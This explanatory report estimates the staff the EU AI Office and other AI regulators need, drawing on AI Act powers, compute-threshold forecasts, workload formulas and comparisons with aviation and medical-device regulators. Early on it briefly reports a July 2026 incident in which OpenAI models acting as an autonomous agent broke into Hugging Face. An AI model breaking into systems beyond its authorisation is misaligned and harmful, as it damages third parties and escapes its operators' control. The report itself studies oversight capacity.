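# How Many Staff and Inspectors Regulators Need to Oversee Fast-Growing AI Development

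## What AI regulators do and what makes their work grow

AI regulators are public bodies that check whether companies building artificial intelligence follow rules on safety, security and transparency. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI Act, is one of the first with binding powers over the developers of the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from these developers, test their models and fine them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranked these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI.

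To use these powers, regulators need enough staff to read what developers send, run or commission the tests, and argue the cases, while the industry they oversee grows quickly. Two questions follow: how many people an AI regulator needs, and whether its oversight can grow as fast as the industry. People were already asking the second question when the powers took effect. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, connected it with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models running as an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

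The AI Office mainly oversees general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. National authorities oversee most other AI systems in their countries, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

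### Training compute and thresholds

A developer trains a model by running a very large number of calculations on text, images and other data. Training compute is the total number of these calculations, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It is a convenient measure for lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training ends and it roughly tracks what a model will be able to do. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer falls under stricter rules.

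The EU uses two compute thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission generally treats a model as a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. That is about the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large dataset. The higher threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times as much. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, a model above this higher threshold counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its provider, the company that puts it on the market, shows otherwise. Such a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do serious damage across the EU to public health, safety, security or rights.

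Providers of all general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

### The tasks

An AI regulator first has to decide which models and companies the rules cover. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, and officials must accept or reject the argument. They also have to look for unreported models, which the Commission can designate on its own initiative under Article 52 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The Commission's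 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

Officials then read the technical documentation, which describes a model's architecture, data, training and testing. The provider has to keep it up to date for as long as the model is in use. Many large developers have signed the GPAI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out ways to comply. A provider that prefers its own methods must explain why they are adequate, and officials have to judge that explanation case by case.

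When the documents leave gaps, the office asks questions. The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use formal powers for cases these do not settle. Under Article 91, the office can formally request information. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the office wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Mondaq reports that the office sent its first requests in late August 2026.

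An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. For instance, testers might give it a series of hacking tasks and record how many it completes. An audit is broader. It compares a developer's models, security or management with a written standard, and much of the work is examining records and interviewing staff. Under *Article 92* in the Commission's text, the AI Office may evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

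Preparing such a test also takes work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to specify the technical means, components and conditions of the access it wants. That access can extend to source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the computers that host it, and the Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would record what the testers do. The Commission may also appoint outside experts. This saves testing hours but adds some vetting hours, because officials must first check each expert's security arrangements and any shared ownership, staff or recent contracts with AI providers. The provider can also object to the choice of expert.

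Checking security means finding out whether an outsider or an employee could steal a model or tamper with it. The office can check this for GPAI models by reviewing documents, asking questions and accessing the hosting infrastructure during an evaluation.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* sets out inspection powers, new in 2026, that let officials enter business premises in the EU, copy records, seal rooms and question staff. These powers cover AI systems under the office's supervision, including products that a company builds on its own GPAI model and systems inside very large online platforms. Articles 91 to 93, which govern the models themselves, contain no power to enter premises, so even a well-staffed office would have to rely on other forms of access when its concern is the model alone.

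Incidents create work that regulators cannot schedule. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay, and officials then have to work out what happened and whether the provider's fixes are sufficient. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Cases also come from outside these reports. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes separate channels for public complaints about AI systems, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on another firm's model. Whistleblowers can write anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, so the inbox needs staff.

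The last task is enforcement. *Article 93* in the Commission's text lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also make a provider's promises binding and close the matter. Under *Article 101*, fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower cap, 1 per cent or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets a single cap for every kind of breach.

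The Commission must follow a long procedure before it can fine a provider. It must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. It must also open its file to the provider's outside lawyers and experts. If a company claims that a document it supplied contains business secrets, officials may have to rule on that document individually. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but its own investigative steps restart that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

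### The workload formula

A simple formula turns these tasks into a number of staff:

*staff needed = sum over all tasks of (cases per year × hours per case) ÷ productive hours per person per year*

The regulatory workload is the total hours that the regulator's tasks require in a year. Productive hours are the hours left in a person's working year after holidays, illness, training and general administration. Dividing the workload by the productive hours per person gives the number of staff needed in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full working time for a year, or the same time shared among several people.

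Take an invented regulator that oversees five developers, each releasing two models a year. Staff spend 300 hours reading the documents for each model and 600 hours evaluating it. They also bring one enforcement case a year, which takes 3,000 hours. If each person has 1,500 productive hours:

- reading: 10 models × 300 hours = 3,000 hours
- evaluation: 10 models × 600 hours = 6,000 hours
- enforcement: 1 case × 3,000 hours = 3,000 hours
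- staff needed: 12,000 ÷ 1,500 = 8 FTE

Coverage is the share of the required work that available staff can do. If the regulator needs eight people and employs six, its coverage is 75 per cent. Inspection capacity is a broader measure of the number and depth of checks a regulator can complete in a year, given its staff, tools, access and legal powers. Two more recruits would bring this regulator to full coverage but add little inspection capacity if developers could refuse them access to the models.

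### Developers, models and hours

The part of the workload that comes from models is itself a product of three numbers:

*model workload = developers × models per developer × hours per model*

In the example this is 5 × 2 × 900, or 9,000 hours. If the number of developers doubles and nothing else changes, the regulator needs 14 people instead of 8. Doubling the number of models per developer or the hours per model has the same effect. If all three double, the regulator needs 50 people. Slower growth also compounds, so an increase of 20 per cent in each of the three raises the model workload by about 73 per cent.

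In practice the three are not quite interchangeable. A new developer brings unfamiliar security arrangements, managers and lawyers, whereas a second model from a known developer lets officials reuse some of what they have learned. The number of models under active supervision can also jump in 2027 even if nobody releases a new one, because models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

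The amount of work some tasks require depends only loosely on the number of models. For example, one popular model with thousands of business customers can generate more complaints than ten obscure ones.

| Task | What adds cases | What adds hours to each case |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is covered | Models near or above a threshold | Disputes over a model's capabilities |
| Reading safety documents | New models and updates | Providers using their own methods of compliance |
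| Requesting information | Gaps in the documents | Incomplete or misleading answers |
| Testing models | Unresolved doubts and expert alerts | Wider capabilities, deeper access |
| Checking security | New developers and facilities | Complex infrastructure |
| Visiting premises | Suspected breaches | Court authorisation, obstruction |
| Investigating incidents | Wider use of models, more reports | Difficulty of reconstructing events |
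| Bringing enforcement cases | Breaches that dialogue fails to fix | Confidentiality claims, appeals |

### Why more compute does not by itself mean more hours

Training compute does not appear in the formula. Under the AI Act, additional duties begin when a model crosses a compute threshold, and they do not increase in proportion to compute after that. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP carries the same duties as one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. For each, the developer sends one notification and one set of documents, and the procedure for fining it is the same.

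Compute affects the workload indirectly. If the threshold stays fixed while large training runs become cheaper, more models and more companies will cross it, which adds cases. Larger training runs also tend to produce more capable models, which adds hours because evaluators have more dangerous abilities to test for. The size of the first effect depends partly on the regulator, because Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would remove the automatic presumption for every model between the two figures, though the Commission could still designate any of them individually.

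Staff hours can also rise when compute stays flat. For example, a developer might connect an existing model to tools that let it browse the internet and run code, and the earlier tests would not cover these new abilities. Hours can fall if automated tests replace manual ones, or if standards become settled enough that officials no longer have to argue each judgement from scratch.

A regulator therefore has to plan for growth in its workload as well as for this year's staffing needs. Suppose it starts with enough staff to cover all its work, and its workload then grows by 73 per cent a year while its staff grows by 30 per cent. After two years it can cover only (1.30 ÷ 1.73)², or about 56 per cent, of its work. To keep up, it would have to increase its staff by 73 per cent a year or spend fewer hours on each case.

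## Forecasts of how many models and developers will need oversight

To plan its recruitment, a regulator needs to estimate how many models and developers it will oversee in a few years' time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from about 23 at the end of 2024. The EU's duties on systemic risk begin at that level of training compute. The paper also forecasts the number of models above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in export rules that the Biden administration issued in January 2025.

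### How the forecast works

The data come from a database of notable AI models kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. A model enters the database if, for example, it cost more than $1 million to train, has over a million monthly users or set a record on a recognised test. Kumar and Manning fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and then worked in four steps:

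1. They projected the total computing power that AI work will use. Past training runs suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, while a forecast by Dean (2024), based on chip supply and data-centre building, suggested 3.4 times. They gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, which produced growth of about 4.1 times a year.
2. They assigned part of this total to training models that developers release: 40 per cent in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models for users, research experiments and other uses.
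3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes. The largest model of the year takes roughly 5 to 50 per cent of it. The split among the others follows past years. In 2023, for instance, about 90 per cent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.
4. They filled each size band with randomly drawn models until its compute ran out, and counted the models above each threshold. They repeated this 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

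The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the range covering the middle 90 per cent of simulations in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Each year adds more models than the year before, but percentage growth slows. The median forecast for 10^25 FLOP nearly doubles in 2025 and rises by 41 per cent in 2028.

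Kumar and Manning also ran their method on 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell inside the 90 per cent ranges. This is a fairly weak test because the data they fitted included those years. They warn that their medians are probably too low for thresholds far below the largest models, since the database leaves out many smaller ones.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead. It estimates that run's compute from investment, chip performance per dollar and training time. It then estimates how many notable models developers will release each year and how much less compute they will use than the largest. Its median forecast is that about 10 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 a year later, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's forecast is close to this until the end of 2026, when they expect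 24 models, but they expect only 47 at the end of 2027. For 2030, Epoch AI forecasts 61 models if investment stalls and 528 if it booms.

Both forecasts can be compared with actual models up to about the middle of 2025. Epoch AI has published a list of 33 models from 12 developers that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP, and it could not rule out another 22. The figure of 33 is about halfway between Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, so it is close to what they forecast for that point. Forecasts for the 10^26 FLOP threshold are harder to check. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above it, but eight others have no numerical estimate because their developers disclosed so little. Where Epoch AI had to infer compute from test scores, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

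The list contains no models from 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months. This is consistent with the 32 new models that Kumar and Manning's medians imply for the year.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because the largest training runs keep growing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, so a training run of any given size also becomes cheaper. Epoch AI found two models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP in 2020, but developers released more than 40 in 2023 alone. By May 2025, Epoch AI put the total at 324 or more.

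A relative threshold moves with the largest training run, for example by covering every new model that uses at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast under this rule is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90 per cent of their simulations between 6 and 35. As compute grows, the models above the threshold mostly get bigger rather than more numerous.

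In the invented example given earlier, each model took 900 hours, or 0.6 of a full-time post. Applying that figure to the medians gives the following staff for new models alone:

| Year | New models above 10^25 FLOP | Staff (FTE) | New models within a factor of ten of the largest | Staff (FTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| 2026 | 32 | 19 | 15 | 9 |
| 2027 | 40 | 24 | 16 | 10 |
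| 2028 | 48 | 29 | 15 | 9 |

The regulator would have to more than double its staff in three years under the fixed threshold, but would barely need to expand under the relative one. Raising the EU's fixed threshold once, from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, would delay the growth in models by only about two years. The higher threshold would cover 81 models in 2028, about the same as the 77 forecast for 10^25 FLOP in 2026.

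The count under the relative threshold stays stable partly because Kumar and Manning draw the largest model's share of compute from the same range in every year from 2025 to 2028, which roughly limits how many other models can be close to it in size. Epoch AI allows that number to change, with 11 such models in 2030 in its median scenario, 3 in its low scenario and 56 in its high scenario. Regulators' workload could still grow under a relative threshold if many more companies trained models close to the largest size.

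A relative threshold also releases models from oversight for reasons unrelated to their safety. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10^25. Once Grok-3 existed, the one-tenth rule would have set the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25, and a new company could have trained a model with twice GPT-4's compute without extra duties. Regulators can reasonably concentrate on the largest models if the danger is that nobody has yet seen what systems of that size can do. But a model that can help someone build a weapon stays dangerous after larger models appear.

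The EU has kept its fixed threshold so far. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports, citing an internal document, that the Commission had given low priority to rules on the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. It also reports that in April the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold, though experts and EU governments had urged one.

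### Training compute as a measure of risk

Fixed and relative thresholds both assume that training compute indicates what a model can do. This assumption was more reliable when developers improved models mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text from a huge dataset. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that it weakened in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train o1 to work through a problem before replying. The model does better when it uses more computing power on each question, but this doesn't count as training compute because it happens after training.

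As a result, a newer and better model can have a smaller training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Small models present a bigger problem for the thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release. Epoch AI thinks that o1 used more than 10^25 FLOP and that o3-mini used less. If so, a pure compute rule would have applied the EU's extra duties to o1 but not to o3-mini, despite their similar ability in coding, which matters for hacking.

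Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year according to estimates cited by Epoch AI. At those rates, a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need between about 7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in three years. Openly released models were six to seven months behind the leading models in cyber capabilities in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

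*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a US licensing system for advanced AI, explains that a regulator has reason to raise its compute threshold to keep the workload manageable, but also to lower it to catch dangerous models that now need less compute. Several thresholds, with simple reporting at the lowest and full certification at the highest, could let the regulator monitor many models with little effort and examine a few in depth.

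Measuring training compute takes staff time too. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that officials would have to settle, such as whether to count compute used to generate artificial training data, and whether to count compute twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. Developers near a threshold have an incentive to choose the answers that keep them below it.

### How many developers there will be

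Neither of the model forecasts predicts the number of developers, which Epoch AI names as a task for future research. That number affects staffing because a new company creates more work for regulators than another model from a company they already know.

One side of the dispute expects training costs to keep the number of developers small. *Certified Safe* predicted that a single leading model would cost perhaps $1 billion to train by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032. It concluded that an industry with many such firms could not survive, so it treated a flood of applicants as a minor problem for the regulator. Spending since then supports the point about cost, and has reached a level few companies can fund. Epoch AI finds that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. According to its *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of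 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes how AI development could spread across more companies. If larger pretraining runs stop producing much better models, the leading companies would stop pulling ahead and would buy fewer chips for pretraining, making chips cheaper and easier to get. More companies could then afford to reach the same level, and researchers would leave the leaders to start their own. Investors who once put billions into one company would spread their money across many. Regulators would then have more developers to follow, and those developers would be trying a wider variety of methods.

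Caputo also considers the opposite outcome, in which the companies with the most computing power keep their advantage. This would happen if progress comes from longer reasoning when models are used, from artificial training data or from automated research. The evidence from 2026 favours this outcome for the very top of the industry. Caputo's spreading-out scenario requires the supply of AI chips to exceed demand, but according to Epoch AI, demand still exceeds supply.

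Much of the disagreement comes from using different thresholds. *Certified Safe* accepts that its argument holds only for the most advanced models of the day. It warned that reproducing the capabilities of a 10^26 FLOP model, which cost over $150 million in 2024, might cost only $1 million by 2028. The same industry can therefore have five companies developing the most advanced models and a hundred above a fixed level of capability. The 12 developers on Epoch AI's list already include the oil company Aramco and the French start-up Mistral alongside Google and OpenAI.

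If developers do multiply, a regulator could save work by tracking the methods they use to improve models. Caputo suggests that there will probably be fewer of these methods than companies pursuing them, so officials could study each method once and monitor similar models as a group. This approach would fail if an unknown company found a method that nobody was monitoring.

### Regulating companies instead of models

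Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid counting models by applying rules to any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power. The rules would cover the company's activities as a whole, including security and the handling of secret research. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US firms develop the most advanced systems.

Under this approach, a company that releases six models instead of three remains one case, and a small but capable model such as o3-mini is covered because of who made it. But each case is larger. In the staffing example above, 40 new models in 2027 would take 36,000 hours. Overseeing ten companies instead would require fewer staff only if each company took less than 3,600 hours a year, or about 2.4 full-time posts. That is a tight limit, since officials would also examine internal systems and staff who might leak or sabotage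 models.

A spending test has weaknesses too. It would miss a small company that cheaply reproduces a dangerous capability, and a fixed threshold would go out of date. In 2023, Anthropic would have fallen below a threshold of $1 billion a year, but by 2026 it was spending that much in about ten days. As spending rose, more companies would exceed the threshold, just as more models exceed a fixed compute threshold over time.

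### What the forecasts leave out

The forecasts count training runs, not the legal cases that regulators handle. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3, but the law may count them as two. In August 2026 the research group AIAL checked which developers had published the training-data summaries that the EU requires. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* could not establish whether OpenAI needed separate summaries for GPT 5.6 Luna and GPT 5.6 Sol, since one might be a version of the other.

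Models that developers offer only in China do not fall under EU rules, which reduces the caseload, while companies that modify other firms' models can add to it. Kumar and Manning include neither effect. Their totals also count every model ever released, including those since withdrawn, so not all 165 releases would be under active supervision.

Part of the growth in compute has come from longer training runs, but Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Leading developers may reach that limit around 2027, and growth could then slow unless they add chips faster.

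Neither forecast estimates the number of hours per case, which is the largest gap. Kumar and Manning's low and high projections imply about 27 and 105 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028. At 900 hours per model, overseeing them would take between 16 and 63 staff, but the 900-hour figure is invented. The median forecast of 48 new models would require about 10 staff at 300 hours per model, or 96 at 3,000 hours.

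## Estimates by comparison with other regulators

A top-down estimate scales staff numbers at regulators in other industries to the size of the AI industry, so it doesn't require guessing the hours per model.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, made an early estimate by examining nine oversight regimes, eight in the US and one in the EU, in fields as different as aircraft safety, credit ratings and nuclear plant cybersecurity. They concluded that a public body auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU could need hundreds of full-time staff.

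### How the calculation works

The method has three steps:

1. Count the staff at an existing regulator who carry out audits, in FTE.
2. Divide by the yearly revenue of the industry they oversee, which gives staff per billion dollars.
3. Multiply by the yearly revenue of the AI industry, which Stein and colleagues put at $25 billion in the US.

The aviation estimate uses a 2021 workforce plan from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which listed 5,140 staff in the flight standards office and 1,354 in the aircraft certification office. It assumes that a third of the flight standards staff worked on certification, inspection and enforcement, and subtracts a fifth of that third to exclude enforcement. It then divides the aircraft certification staff equally among their office's six tasks and counts two of those tasks. The total is about 1,822 full-time equivalent staff. US revenue from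 commercial aircraft was about $63 billion, which gives 28.92 staff per billion dollars. Multiplying by 25 gives about 720 staff for AI.

The same steps give very different answers for other industries:

| Regulated activity | Audit staff (FTE) | Industry revenue ($ billion) | Stated staff per $ billion | Staff for a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 0.36 | 66.67 | 1,670 |
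| Aviation | 1,822 | 63 | 28.92 | 720 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 11 | 0.81 | 13.58 | 340 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 185 | 6.54 | 160 |
| Radio devices | 8 | 9.7 | 0.24 | 6 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 161 | 0.19 | 5 |
| Company accounts | 2 | 145 | about 0 | under 1 |

Stein and colleagues published these results as ranges, such as 600 to 900 staff for aviation and 100 to 200 for medical devices. They based their conclusion of "hundreds" of staff on the upper rows of the table. It applies if AI's risks remain severe and uncertain and a few companies dominate the market, because public bodies in such industries tend to do the audits themselves.

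The figures cover only people who collect and judge evidence, so a whole regulator would be larger. Stein and colleagues reproduce data from the legal scholar Rory Van Loo that indicate roughly how many lawyers to add. At the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), staff who monitor companies make up more than 85 per cent of monitors and lawyers combined. At that ratio, lawyers would add at most about 130 people to the aviation figure. At the Federal Trade Commission, monitors make up only 3 per cent. An AI regulator that spent most of its time on contested fines could therefore need far more lawyers than the FAA.

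Stein and colleagues call their result "only a first, simplistic estimate". They warn that the size of the AI industry does not necessarily match the demand for audits, and that the answer depends on the jurisdiction. They also did not measure how well the nine regimes work. If one of those regulators has too few inspectors, an AI regulator modelled on it will have too few as well.

### Problems with the inputs

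The published nuclear figures do not produce the stated ratio of 66.67 staff per billion dollars. Dividing 36 staff by $0.36 billion gives 100 staff per billion dollars, which would mean 2,500 staff for AI. The stated ratio would be correct if the nuclear figure were 24 staff instead of 36.

The count of 36 is also questionable. It combines the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's programmes for cybersecurity, workers' fitness for duty, and exercises in which mock attackers test a plant's guards, with 12 staff assigned to each. Counting only the cybersecurity programme gives about 830 staff for AI. Both 830 and 2,500 fall outside the published range of 1,250 to 2,000.

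The revenue figure is a bigger problem because it measures sales of cybersecurity for nuclear plants, while the nuclear industry itself earns far more than $0.36 billion. The comparable figure for AI would be spending on the security of AI systems, but the calculation uses the revenue of the whole AI industry. The power grid row has the same mismatch. Neither row is a sound basis for a staffing figure, so the main evidence for needing hundreds of people comes from aviation and medical devices.

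Those two rows also contain guesses. The aviation result of 720 assumes that a third of the FAA's flight standards staff work on certification, inspection and enforcement. It would rise to about 1,000 if half did and fall to about 500 if only a fifth did. For medical devices, Stein and colleagues estimated the number of auditors from the share of managers who worked in the relevant FDA office.

The lower rows have faults too, though correcting some of them changes little. The stated ratio for radio devices matches worldwide revenue instead of US revenue. Using US revenue raises the result from 6 staff to about 20. The row for company accounts counts two officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission, who handle board appointments and budget approval for a separate auditing regulator. It leaves out that regulator's own staff, so it is of very little use for estimating how many people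 it takes to check company accounts.

### Choosing the industry to compare with

Even with perfect inputs, someone would have to decide which industry AI resembles. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven factors and averaged the scores. The factors include how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could be hurt, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how concentrated the market is.

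Nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66, aviation 2.43, medical devices 2.29, power grid cybersecurity 1.86 and credit ratings 1.5. AI's score ranges from 1.7 to 2.86 because people disagree about how dangerous it is. That range includes every industry in the table from power grid cybersecurity upwards, so the scores can't be used to decide whether an AI regulator needs 160 staff or more than 1,000.

The scores support part of the argument. Industries with higher scores generally have more audit staff per billion dollars, and this remains roughly true without the two cybersecurity rows. It makes sense for a regulator to employ more people when mistakes can kill and outsiders cannot easily check a product. But there are only a handful of cases, and the researchers scored them themselves. Each industry also appears at only one point in time, so the data cannot show whether regulators need to grow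 in proportion to revenue, as the method assumes.

### Updating the AI industry's revenue

That assumption matters because AI revenue has risen very quickly. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) cites unnamed sources, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) relies on a single source. If both figures are right, the two companies together are earning about $135 billion a year.

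This total is uncertain. *The Business Times* reported OpenAI's figure as over $40 billion in August, weeks before the Axios report. Using that number lowers the total to about $105 billion. Both companies' figures are also annualised, meaning they project recent sales over a full year. The table applies the original ratios to each total.

| Comparator | $25 billion | $105 billion | $135 billion |
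|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 160 | 690 | 880 |
| Aviation | 720 | 3,000 | 3,900 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity, stated ratio | 1,670 | 7,000 | 9,000 |

With the corrected nuclear ratio of 100, the last figure would be 13,500.

The old and new totals are not fully comparable, because the $25 billion was an estimate for generative AI in the US, while the $135 billion is the worldwide revenue of two companies and excludes Google, Meta and all others. With these figures, the method's estimate grows more than fivefold in about two years.

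The number of models has grown more slowly. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the total above 10^25 FLOP a little more than triples between the end of 2024 and the end of 2026. A regulator that employed 3,900 people to oversee the 32 new models forecast for 2026 would have about 120 people per model, which is probably more than the work would require.

Revenue grows faster than the work of oversight because a developer can sell the same model to ten times as many customers, while officials still read one set of safety documents and evaluate one model. Customers add work mainly through incidents and complaints, and revenue is a reasonable guide to that part of the job. Revenue can also understate the work, because a price cut can reduce revenue while use of the model, and the harm it could do, increases.

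Staffing estimates based on revenue also leave out some of the models that worry regulators most. A company that gives away a powerful model may earn little from it, and one that keeps its best model for internal research earns no sales revenue from it. A start-up with no sales could train a dangerous system, but this method would give the regulator no extra staff to oversee it.

The ratio also treats concentrated and fragmented industries alike. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding up the results. Stein and colleagues give medical equipment a score of 191 on this index, which indicates many small producers. For AI, they assume six companies and a score of 1,875. A billion dollars in medical device sales may come from dozens of manufacturers, each with its own products and factories, while one AI company may sell that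 much in a few days.

The ratios are also hard to apply to a single jurisdiction. If the EU accounted for a fifth of the $135 billion, the aviation ratio would give about 780 staff and the medical ratio about 180. But European officials need to understand the same models as American ones, and reviewing a model's documents takes just as much work when most of its customers live elsewhere. Using worldwide revenue in each jurisdiction instead would make every regulator large enough to inspect the whole industry alone.

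For these reasons, the updated figures are poor recruitment targets. The original estimate is more useful as evidence that regulators that directly check complex, dangerous products employ many specialists. Stein and colleagues count 70 to 90 per cent of the people auditing aviation and medical devices as technical staff. At that share, a team of 720 would need at least 500 technical specialists.

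### Staffing proposals for the EU

Staffing proposals for the EU's AI Office are much lower than the updated results. They can look contradictory because they refer to different parts of the office. It has six units, including ones that support robotics research and AI for social benefit, but two do most of the enforcement of the AI Act. The AI Safety unit handles the most advanced models, and the Regulation and Compliance unit works on the Act more widely. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the exact division between the two is unclear.

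Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, wanted the AI Office to have over 200 staff implementing the rules by the end of 2025. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) specifies that these staff would work in units A2 and A3. These are the compliance and safety units, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025), so the figure excludes the rest of the office.

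Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose AI models, according to Christoph. Transformer separately reported that the whole AI Office would have 160 staff if it completed its 2025 recruitment plans, but that figure includes staff who do other work.

Gardhouse and colleagues report that the independent experts who led the drafting of the GPAI Code of Practice also proposed staffing levels of 100 FTE in the safety unit and 200 FTE across all staff implementing the AI Act.

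| Proposal | Staff | Who it covers | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice drafters | 100 | AI Safety unit | Not stated |
| Pour Demain | At least 160 | Supervisors of GPAI models | 2030 |
| Code of Practice drafters | 200 | All AI Act implementation | Not stated |
| Voss | Over 200 | Compliance and safety units | End of 2025 |

The proposals mostly agree when grouped this way. Two would assign 100 to 160 people to general-purpose models, and the other two would assign about 200 to the wider job of applying the Act. Voss also wrote that most of the capacity should go to the most advanced models, which would mean more than 100 of his 200 people. All four proposals would require a large expansion, since the safety unit has just over 40 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

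None of these figures includes the national authorities that oversee most other AI systems. Gardhouse and colleagues found that Germany's draft law alone proposed 100 full-time-equivalent staff for its national body, which would also run a service desk for companies and a scheme for testing AI systems under supervision.

The reasoning behind the proposals is thin. Voss argued top-down from two comparisons, without a calculation. The first was with the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The responsible commissioner had promised to expand that team to 200. The second was with the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which then had over 150 staff and no law to enforce. Voss took this as a sign that the EU was far behind. However, the UK institute exists to research and test AI, so its size reflects how much research the government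 wants to fund and is a weak guide to how many people a regulator needs.

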